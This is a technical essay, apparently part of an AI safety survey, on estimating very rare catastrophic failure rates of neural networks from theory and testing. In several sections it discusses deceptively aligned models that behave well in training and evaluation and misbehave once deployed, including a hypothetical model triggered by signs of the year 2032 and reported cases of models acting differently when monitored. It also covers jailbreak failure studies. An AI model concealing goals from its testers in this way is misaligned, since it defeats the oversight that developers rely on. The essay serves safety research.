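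For a language model that engineers have trained only to imitate text, there is a more direct link between loss and rare outputs. The part of its loss above the floor, the excess loss, equals the KL divergence between real text and the model's text. Suppose that a certain kind of reply never occurs in real text but the model produces it with probability q. Then the excess loss over a whole reply is at least ln(1/(1 − q)), which means that

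q ≤ 1 − e^(−excess loss).

If a model's excess loss over a whole reply is 0.01 nats, up to 1% of its replies could be of a kind that no person would write. Excess loss adds up across tokens, so at 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token reply has an excess of 5 nats and the bound rises to 99%. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require an excess of about a billionth of a nat over the whole reply.

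### What the mean and the variance leave open

Someone who also knows the variance can do better. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that a quantity exceeds its mean μ by k standard deviations σ:

P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

For six standard deviations the limit is 1/37. How close a real distribution comes to it depends on its shape, as three distributions with the same mean and variance show:

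| Distribution | Chance of exceeding the mean by six standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Gaussian (the normal bell curve) | 1 in a billion |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 1,050 (9.5 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Least favourable | 1 in 37 |

Student's t distribution is bell-shaped like the Gaussian but has thicker tails. A theorist who predicted the mean and variance perfectly, but assumed a Gaussian when the truth was Student's t with three degrees of freedom, would underestimate the probability of a value at least six standard deviations above the mean by a factor of almost a million. The worst case for a given mean and variance is a distribution with only two values, one six standard deviations above the mean, with probability 1/37, and the other a sixth of a standard deviation below it.

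A few thousand samples would usually reveal that mistake, but they would not reveal that a quantity which otherwise follows a Gaussian behaves quite differently in one case in a million.

More moments (averages of higher powers) give tighter bounds. Applying Markov's inequality to the fourth power of a standard Gaussian gives a limit of 0.23% at six standard deviations, and applying it to the 36th power gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The same trick works with an exponential:

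P(X ≥ a) ≤ e^(−λa) × E[e^(λX)], for any positive λ.

For any λ > 0, the probability that X is at least a is no more than e^(−λa) E[e^(λX)]. If the exponential average E[e^(λX)] is no larger than a standard Gaussian's for every λ, then setting λ = a bounds this probability by e^(−a²/2), which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ when a is 6. So an average can give a very small bound, provided that rare, extreme values weigh heavily in it. For Student's t, the exponential average is infinite, so the method gives no useful bound.

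Whether a neural network's outputs have thin enough tails has to be tested by experiment, and one experiment's results were discouraging. Hilton's team studied small language models of one to four layers and modeled their logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token, as Gaussian. The Gaussian curve that fit most of the scores didn't fit the tails.

### Large deviations in wide networks

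Theorists can prove much more about networks with random weights. In 1996 Neal showed that the output of a network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian as the layer gets wider, and others have since extended this to deep networks. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Ross, 2025) studies how good the approximation is when the weights are random but not necessarily Gaussian. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance between the output of such a network and its Gaussian limit. This is the root-mean-square distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

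A distribution can have a heavy tail even when its Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian limit is small. If the limit has a standard deviation of 1 and the distance is 0.01, 2.8 millionths of the probability could move from the middle of the curve to six standard deviations out. That is about 2,800 times as much as the Gaussian has there.

Large deviation theory, a branch of probability, deals with such tails directly. It covers families of random quantities Xₙ for which unusual outcomes become exponentially unlikely as n grows:

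P(Xₙ in B) ≈ exp(−n × the smallest value of I(x) in B).

Here B is a set of unusual outcomes and I is the rate function, which measures how unlikely each one is. For the share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, the rate at 90% heads is 0.368, so the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁶ for at least 90 heads in 100 tosses, compared with an exact probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cramér's theorem supplies the rate function for averages of independent quantities. It requires the exponential average E[e^(λX)] to be finite for λ near zero, so it assumes thin tails.

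*Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026) proves a principle of this kind for fully connected networks of any depth. The theorem covers the network's output on a whole bounded set of inputs at once. It applies to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common nonlinear step that earlier results either excluded or handled only at a finite number of inputs. So, for a fixed c, the chance that a random network of width n produces an output larger than c√n anywhere in the set shrinks exponentially with n. In one respect this is what safety researchers want, since all but a tiny fraction of such networks stay within the limit on every input in the set.

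The theorem is still far from a bound on failures. A typical output has a size of about 1 at any width, so at a width of 10,000 the theorem is about outputs roughly 100 times larger than usual, while a harmful answer need not be large at all. The "≈" also means that the formula fixes only the leading term in the exponent as n goes to infinity. The formula would remain correct if the true probability were e^√n times larger, which is a factor of about 10⁴³ at a width of 10,000.

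The biggest gap is that these results assume random weights, as in a network before training. Macci and colleagues call large deviations during training a largely open problem, with some work on networks with one hidden layer. Other work is extending the theory to new architectures, as in *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026). The Alignment Research Center points out that even a correct catastrophe probability for a random network would be a terrible estimate for a trained one, because training selects the weights. For now, large deviation theory can't supply the missing assumption about the tails of a trained network.

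### When the inputs change

Suppose someone does know that a network fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on inputs from D. Let A be the set of inputs on which it fails, and let Q be the distribution of inputs it meets in use. If no input is more than κ times as likely under Q as under D, then

P_Q(A) ≤ κ × P_D(A),

because each failing input adds at most κ times as much to the total as before.

The largest density ratio, κ, can easily be huge. If each word of a hundred-word prompt is 10% more likely under Q than under D, the whole prompt is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times more likely, and the bound rises from 10⁻⁹ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If an attacker always sends the same prompt, κ is one divided by that prompt's probability under D, which makes the bound worthless when the prompt is a failing one.

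Hilton cares about tiny probabilities mainly because distribution shift can increase them a lot. He describes a hypothetical model that internally checks every input for signs that the year is 2032, and behaves well until it finds them. If D contains no convincing document from 2032, the measured failure rate is zero and κ is infinite. An engineer could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but an intelligent model would probably detect the inconsistencies.

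A weaker and more common way to describe a shift is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new inputs:

KL = E[ln(Q(x)/D(x))], with x drawn from Q.

Sorting the inputs into just two groups, those that cause failure and those that don't, can only reduce the divergence. If p is the old failure probability and q the new one, then

KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

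A little algebra turns this into a simpler bound:

P_Q(A) ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/P_D(A)).

For a shift of one nat and an old failure probability of 10⁻⁹, this gives (1 + 0.69)/20.7, or about 8%. Solving the previous inequality exactly gives 5.9%, and a shift that multiplies the probability of every failing input by the same factor reaches that figure. Even much smaller shifts leave a lot of room:

| Shift (KL, in nats) | Highest possible failure probability, starting from 10⁻⁹ |
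|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5.9% |

Making the network safer on the old inputs barely helps. Reducing the failure probability under D from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ would lower the simple bound for a one-nat shift only from 8% to 4%. With the failure probability at 10⁻⁹, guaranteeing a new probability below one in a million would require a shift smaller than about 0.000006 nats.

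These figures describe the least favourable shift of a given size, and most shifts are very different from it. Suppose a company restricts its product to a particular 37% of its users, whose queries don't overlap with anyone else's. This is also a shift of one nat, but it makes failure at most 2.7 times as likely, because no query's probability rises by more than that factor. The KL divergence alone doesn't distinguish this shift from one that moves 6% of all use onto the failing inputs. The average of the squared density ratio under D gives an intermediate bound, since the new failure probability is at most the square root of the product of that average and P_D(A). If the average is 10 and P_D(A) is 10⁻⁹, the limit is 10⁻⁴.

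These bounds help only if someone can say how far the inputs will shift, and developers don't know what people will ask next year. They can choose a broader D instead. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs. In the extreme case, every string of text would be equally likely, so D would include every failing input but give each a negligible probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 20-token prompt would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so κ could be as large as 10⁹⁴. Hilton prefers to randomise specific details, such as the name of the president in a made-up article from the future, hoping that the model will treat some of the resulting articles as genuine.

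The Center acknowledges that these measures would miss a deceptively aligned system that knows it will meet a particular input its testers can't construct. To catch such a system, the testers would have to understand future inputs as well as it does.

### When the theory is wrong

A theory that predicts a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ may also be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is only the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

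P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the theory is flawed, and if it is, the failure rate is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the probability of failure. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the theory's figure of 10⁻⁹. Lowering the theory's figure to 10⁻¹² would leave the total almost unchanged.

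A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a modelling error. The designers had ignored the reactions of one kind of lithium, so the bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

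Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but their example of a flawed safety argument comes from an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. A safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the experts behind the analysis had overlooked a selection effect, since people can only observe a planet that has survived. The researchers' corrected estimate was lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw had not made the original analysis understate the risk.

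Particle physicists have quoted probabilities much smaller than 10⁻⁹. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, discussing black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is easy to calculate similarly small probabilities in machine learning. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once, and each of the 20 corresponding features of the network is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is also 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single unusual kind of input activates all of them, and one input in a million is of that kind, the true probability is 10⁻⁶.

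Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument puts a probability extremely low, nearly every alternative is higher, so an error in the argument is more likely to mean that the true probability is higher than that it is lower. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* reaches a similar conclusion from prior beliefs. Moving far from a prior takes strong evidence, and a flaw in that evidence should move one back towards the prior. An argument that one trusts 99% can therefore lower a probability by at most a factor of about a hundred. The essay makes an exception for lotteries. Someone who has misunderstood a lottery with a billion players still has no reason to think that it favours a particular player, so that player's chance stays at one in a billion.

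That exception may or may not apply to AI catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that a system won't stumble into one by chance. If so, a system that isn't trying to cause harm would have a very low failure rate even if the theory about it were wrong. For a system with harmful goals, the rate could be close to 1. P(failure | flawed) therefore depends largely on how likely one thinks it is that the system has such goals, and researchers disagree about that.

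Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments for the same conclusion. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that the black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would keep an electric charge and so would have shown up in the effects of cosmic rays, and that old stars would not have survived if the black holes could grow fast. As with layered protections, having several arguments helps only if they don't share a flaw. Two theories of deep learning that both treated features as independent would not count as separate arguments.

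Testing can also help, as software engineers have shown. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is confident, but not certain, that a system's failure probability is below y. If the expert's doubt is x, the failure probability is at worst x + y − xy, which assumes that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. For example, to support a claim of 10⁻³ using y = 10⁻⁴, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴.

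The worst-case failure probability drops quickly once the system has run without failing, because a successful run rules out a system that always fails. In one of their examples, an expert has 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0005. The worst case is 0.0105 before any testing and 0.00057 after 50 successful runs. The same formula applies to a theory of deep learning. With 99.9% confidence in a predicted failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the worst case is about 10⁻³ without tests and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ after a million tests without a failure. Those tests alone would support only a limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, so the theory and the tests together support a much lower limit than either does alone.

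Bishop and colleagues assume that the tests represent real use and that the testers notice every failure. The 2032 model would pass a million tests and then fail, so the calculation holds only for the distribution the tests came from. The 99.9% is also hard to justify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that an AI system lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, though trying to do it can improve the argument.

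### What a theory of averages would have to add

To bound the probability of rare events, a theory would have to predict an average that those events substantially affect. Suppose researchers give each output a danger score s and count a score of 20 or more as a failure. If a theory shows that the average of e^(1.5s) is at most 10,000, then by the exponential version of Markov's inequality, the failure probability is at most 10,000 × e⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The prediction needn't be precise, because even if the true average were ten times higher, the limit would still be about 10⁻⁸.

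Measuring that average on samples won't work. If a score of 20 comes up once in a billion outputs, those outputs alone add about 10,700 to the average, and a million samples would probably include none of them. Researchers could instead extrapolate from the highest scores they have seen, using extreme value theory, or calculate the average from the network's weights. Either way, the result would have to hold for the particular network that training produced, because a result about typical networks might not apply to it.

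The theory would also have to specify a set of input distributions and a limit on the density ratio for each. Engineers can sometimes design a system so that both are known. In randomized smoothing, they average a classifier's answers over random noise added to the input. The noise around two nearby inputs overlaps by a known amount, so the average at one input yields a guarantee for every input close to it.

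## Whether theory can predict which model training produces

Running the same training recipe twice produces two different networks, because the weights start at random values, the examples arrive in a random order, and small differences in the chips' arithmetic add up. Learning mechanics describes what such runs have in common, but a company releases the network from one run. To say anything about that network, a theorist needs to know how much runs can differ, and in which respects.

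### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data (new examples from the same source as the training data).

A model with two weights shows how this happens. It predicts ax₁ + bx₂, and the right answer is always x₁, but in the training data x₂ happens to equal x₁. Any weights with a + b = 1 then give zero error. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so the difference a − b stays at its random starting value d. Training ends at a = (1 + d)/2 and b = (1 − d)/2. Runs that start with d = 0.4 and d = −0.4 end with a = 0.7 and a = 0.3, and both models are perfect on held-out data where x₂ also equals x₁. If the sensor that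 supplies x₂ later breaks and reads zero, the first model gives 70% of the right answer and the second gives 30%. A theorist who knows the distribution of the starting weights can predict the average and spread of these errors over many runs, but can't tell from held-out accuracy which run came out well.

Engineers are more familiar with a different failure, in which a model does well on the training data by learning the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images, so every accurate run would learn to use them and would fail in the same way on images without them. In an underspecified pipeline, the runs fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

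To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They checked that held-out performance stayed the same, then ran stress tests. Some compared performance across subgroups, such as people with different skin types. Others used shifted data, such as noisy images, or changed one detail of an input to see whether the answer changed when it shouldn't. They tested production-grade systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. For the language experiments, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. In every application, models with equal held-out performance behaved differently on the stress tests.

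*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical-imaging studies to show that researchers need more evidence to claim that one model beats another once they allow for differences between random seeds.

### Language models trained on the same data

Language models vary between runs too. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the average KL divergence per token between models that differed only in their seeds. After an initial uniform phase, the models became more alike, then sharply less alike, and then, except for the smaller models, slowly more alike again. Larger models converged again faster. The models agreed less reliably on infrequent words than on common ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to infer one model's rare behaviour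 from another's.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, looked directly at safety failures. They took 25 data recipes (ways of choosing, filtering and mixing training text) and, for each recipe, three models with a billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get round safety training, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. Finally, they compared these rates, prompt by prompt, between pairs of models:

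| What the two models share, besides the type of safety training | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Once the pretraining run changes, changing the data as well makes little further difference. Even reusing the same seed doesn't guarantee the same model. Chang and colleagues retrained one model twice on their own hardware, with the same seed, starting weights and order of examples as the original. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds did.

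The data matter more for how often a model fails than for which prompts make it fail. The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though the margins of error are wide. A theory could therefore predict a model's failure rate from its data fairly well and still be of little help in identifying which prompts to worry about. Red teams face a similar problem, because the most effective of 91 attack templates on one model remained the most effective after a new pretraining run in only 27% of comparisons, compared with 67% when only the safety training was new.

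A correlation of 0.811 is still high. Nearly all the models refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest tricks, so any two agree to some extent. The models are small by current standards, and 20 replies per prompt can measure only common failures. Nobody knows whether failures that occur once in a billion uses vary as much between runs, though the disagreement over rare words makes it unlikely that they vary less.

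### Deceptive alignment

In the example with two weights, the models match on the training data by accident. A deceptively aligned model would match a benign one deliberately, because it would have a goal its developers didn't intend and could work out that it was in training. If it pursued its goal openly, its loss would rise and training would change its weights. If it behaved as the developers wanted, the goal would survive until release. Developers would therefore see good behaviour in training from either model.

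Let f be the benign model, g the deceptive one, and D the distribution of training and test inputs. If g(x) = f(x) for every input that D can produce, then

E[h(f(x))] = E[h(g(x))], with x drawn from D,

for any quantity h that anyone might choose to average. This includes the loss, the error rate on any subgroup, the chance that a catastrophe detector flags the output, and the exponential average of a danger score. No bound that starts from an average over D can separate the two models, however cleverly a theorist chooses the average. If both already have the lowest loss the data allow, gradient descent doesn't push either towards the other. They differ only on inputs outside D, such as convincing signs that the model is in use.

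*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models behaved safely during monitored evaluations and differently in deployment. These experiments suggest that models can tell the two situations apart, but we can't infer from them how often training produces a hidden long-term goal.

Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce a deceptive model. Those who expect deception often argue by counting goals. Few possible goals match what the developers intended, but almost any long-term goal would give a capable model a reason to behave well in training, so they conclude that most models that fit the data would be deceptive. Critics reply that a count of possibilities isn't a probability unless training is equally likely to find each one. The vast majority of functions that fit a training set give nonsense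 on other inputs, yet trained networks usually generalise. Settling the argument would require knowing which solutions training tends to find among those that fit the data.

### Singular learning theory

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, approach that question through singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Most of its results concern Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and, after seeing n examples, multiplies each one by e^(−n × loss). Adding up the results over a region of similar solutions gives a number Z, and the region's probability is proportional to Z. Its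 free energy is F = −log Z, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures complexity. After n examples, the data can't rule out weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest, and λ describes how quickly the volume of those weights shrinks as n grows. If the loss rises like w² on either side of its minimum, those weights form an interval whose width shrinks like n^(−1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises like w⁴, the valley is flatter and the width shrinks like n^(−1/4), so λ is 1/4. A flatter valley counts as simpler because the learner doesn't have to specify its weights as precisely.

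The two terms can favour different solutions. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.11 and λ = 5, and a more accurate one with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 25:

| Examples n | F, simple solution | F, accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 145 | 273 |
| 10,000 | 1,146 | 1,230 |
| 19,800 | 2,227 | 2,227 |
| 100,000 | 11,058 | 10,288 |

The accurate solution takes over when n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, here 20/0.01 = 2,000, which happens at about 19,800 examples. The change is abrupt. With 19,000 examples the odds favour the simple solution by about 1,100 to 1, and with 21,000 they favour the accurate one by about 57,000 to 1. (The formula leaves out terms that grow like log log n, which could shift the crossing point.)

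Rare errors postpone the crossing. If the simple solution differs from the accurate one only by losing an extra 10 nats on one example in a billion, the difference in loss is 10⁻⁸ nats, and with the same λs the simple solution stays favoured until n reaches about 49 billion. When the losses are exactly equal, as they would be for a benign model and a deceptive one that match on D, the first term cancels and more data only increase the simpler solution's advantage. The outcome then depends on which of the two has the lower λ, which nobody knows. A deceptive model needs some machinery for recognising when it is safe to misbehave. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, so a shortcut that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler than the values themselves.

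Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude from this that anyone who aligns models by shaping the data they learn from needs a theory of how patterns in the data become structures inside the network, and how those structures determine its behaviour in new conditions. Most alignment techniques work by changing this data, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers might choose data for which the intended behaviour is the single best solution and still get a simpler, worse one, because they have only finitely many examples. They can't detect this from the loss, since networks with the same loss can compute their answers differently and so behave differently in new conditions.

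The evidence that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian inference is limited. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights with the highest posterior probability. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. During training the networks first approached a general solution with a lower λ, then settled on a memorising solution with a higher λ. This matches the Bayesian pattern if training for more steps has the same effect as increasing n. The experiment also shows that a preference for simplicity can help developers, since the simpler solution here was the one that generalised.

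Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to argue that trial and error won't be enough. Early builders managed by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents followed, and safety came to require thermodynamics. This is a good argument for having some theory, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one. Researchers can estimate λ for a network they already have, but they can't yet list the solutions that a large training run might reach, let alone say which are deceptive.

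### Dangerous predictors at every level of loss

Bengio and colleagues instead design a training process for which they can argue that dangerous results are rare. Their system, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a broad prior and a fixed set of n observations. They record most text in the data as "this source claimed X" instead of "X", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say without adopting their goals.

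Bengio and colleagues require that no training signal depend on what happens after anyone uses an answer, a condition they call consequence-invariance. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. Formally, relabelling futures that the prior treats as equally likely must leave the training process unchanged. A separate guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would make a harmful event H noticeably more likely than giving no answer would. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of H, by more than a chosen limit A compared with a system that never answers.

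They consider only harms that need many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns in each conversation. Countless different sets of errors give a Predictor the same loss, but few include all the errors this harm needs. If 1% of the Predictors at a given loss made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

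The central theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands by loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, as they are before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. The probability on the left is a sum over bands. Each term is the chance of landing in a band times the fraction of dangerous Predictors in that band. After training, that fraction is at most C × R, and the chances of landing in each band add up to 1, so the sum is at most C × R. With R = 10⁻¹² and C = 1,000, the bound is one in a billion.

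Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is merely algebraic once one accepts that training doesn't enrich the dangerous set too much. The guarantee therefore depends on C and R being small, and they concede that neither can be computed directly in practice. Their figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only an illustration, and it is so small because it assumes independent errors, which the theorem doesn't. A common cause would make R far larger, just as it would make the detector's 20 features more likely to be active at once. For example, a single flaw that led a Predictor to underestimate this kind of harm everywhere would produce all 10,000 errors together.

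The argument depends most on the assumption about C. Consequence-invariance removes one reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors, but it doesn't rule out others. For example, if treating every polite conversation as harmless were a simple rule that fit most of the data, training might settle on it, and the resulting errors would be correlated without any signal about consequences. Singular learning theory makes this worry more specific because it predicts that learners favour flat, simple regions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors coincide with the flat, high-volume directions of the loss.

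They suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Another possible test is whether gradients or curvature, which training responds to, can predict which Predictors are dangerous.

The design improves on held-out accuracy in one respect. Its objective has a unique minimum at Pₙ, so a deceptive Predictor can't exactly match the honest one's loss, though it might come very close. Bengio and colleagues require safety-relevant questions to get a substantial share of the training weight, but a particular harmful plan could depend on a tiny part of that share.

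They also assume that the guardrail is adequate for Pₙ itself, because many small permitted risks could add up. With that assumption and unlimited computation, they get safety in the limit without any assumption about C, but the result doesn't cover a Predictor after a finite amount of training. The argument also leaves out misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, and today's chatbots, which developers train first to imitate text and then to earn human approval. For now, Scientist AI is a list of requirements, and some of its parts have no finished algorithm.

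### The probability of a safe model

If either theory worked, it would give the probability that a training run produces a safe model, which is different from the failure rate of the model the run produced. Suppose each of 10,000 models fails at random once in 10,000 uses. Now suppose one of the 10,000 fails every time it is used outside testing and the rest never fail. The average failure rate in use is the same. In the first case, testers who try any one model a hundred thousand times should see it fail. In the second, every model passes its tests, including the bad one.

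This risk also grows with the number of training runs rather than the number of queries. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a deceptive model, a thousand independent runs have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one. Ten billion queries to a model that isn't deceptive add nothing to this risk. If each query instead had a small chance of failure, that many queries would make at least one failure nearly certain.

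"Safe" also has a limited meaning in the theorem. If the limit A is 0.1 and the harmful event would have a 1% chance without the system, a Predictor that isn't dangerous may still raise that chance to 1.1%. These probabilities come from Pₙ, which could be wrong about the world, and any tiny bound is only as credible as the argument behind it. To learn about a particular network, researchers have to study it directly, either by following its training step by step and building an explanation along the way, or by testing it after training.

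## Forecasting rare failures from tests

Engineers who test a finished network don't need to know which network training was likely to produce, but they may need an impractical number of tests. If a network fails with probability p on each independent query, the chance that n queries all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n do go well, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that result had only a 5% chance:

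(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p the solution is ln 20/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand tests with no failures support a limit of 0.3%. A limit of one in a billion requires three billion tests with no failures, or about 4.7 billion with one failure.

A network also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in a billion queries has only a 5% chance of answering three billion without a failure. For a 95% chance, it must fail at most about once in 58 billion.

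### What safety engineers concluded

Engineers who write flight software ran into this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a program that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten because the systems are expensive.

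Butler and Finelli also argued that programmers can't save testing time by extrapolating how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to 0.08% after six. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates predicts that the program will meet the flight target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Even if the line is exactly right, testers have to see a bug cause a failure before they can fix it.

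Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and the known reliability of a system's parts. They found that combining these lets engineers justify claims of higher reliability, but that no existing method could validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

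The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. If human drivers cause about one death per hundred million miles, automated cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need more than eleven years to cover that distance, and a major software update would arguably restart the count.

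Nobody has found a way round the rule of three, so engineers have looked for ways to make do with weaker evidence from tests. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't give a low enough limit on the failure rate for avionics, but questions whether the software needs one. A software failure doesn't always cause an accident, since a pilot or a backup system may catch it, and engineers can fix a fault after it first appears. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes another approach, in which engineers pair a complex program with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the complex program fails on one demand in 10,000, and the backup has a one in 10,000 chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most 10⁻⁸, provided that doubts about the two are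 unrelated. No one could claim that a general-purpose language model is so likely to be free of faults.

Testing a language model is easier in some respects than testing an aircraft, because engineers can run many copies at once. A popular chatbot answers billions of queries a day, so three billion tests amount to at most a few days of ordinary use. If each test cost one cent to run and check, the total would be $30 million. Finding three billion queries that represent future use and judging the answers correctly is harder. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating deployment, but this method also loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

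### Learning from near misses

A test without a failure can still be informative if testers record how close it came to one. For example, an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall looks at the highest water level in each past year and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate to levels nobody has recorded.

The central theorem of extreme value theory concerns the largest of many independent draws from the same distribution. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types as the number of draws grows. Thin-tailed distributions such as the Gaussian lead to the Gumbel type, heavy-tailed distributions to the Fréchet type, and many distributions with a fixed upper limit to the reverse Weibull type.

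One formula, the generalised Pareto distribution, covers all three. For a value Y that has already passed a high threshold u, the chance that it also exceeds y is approximately

(1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail and a negative one means an upper limit. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−(y − u)/β), the thin-tailed case. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses the heavy-tailed version in a toy model of sudden AI catastrophes, without data.

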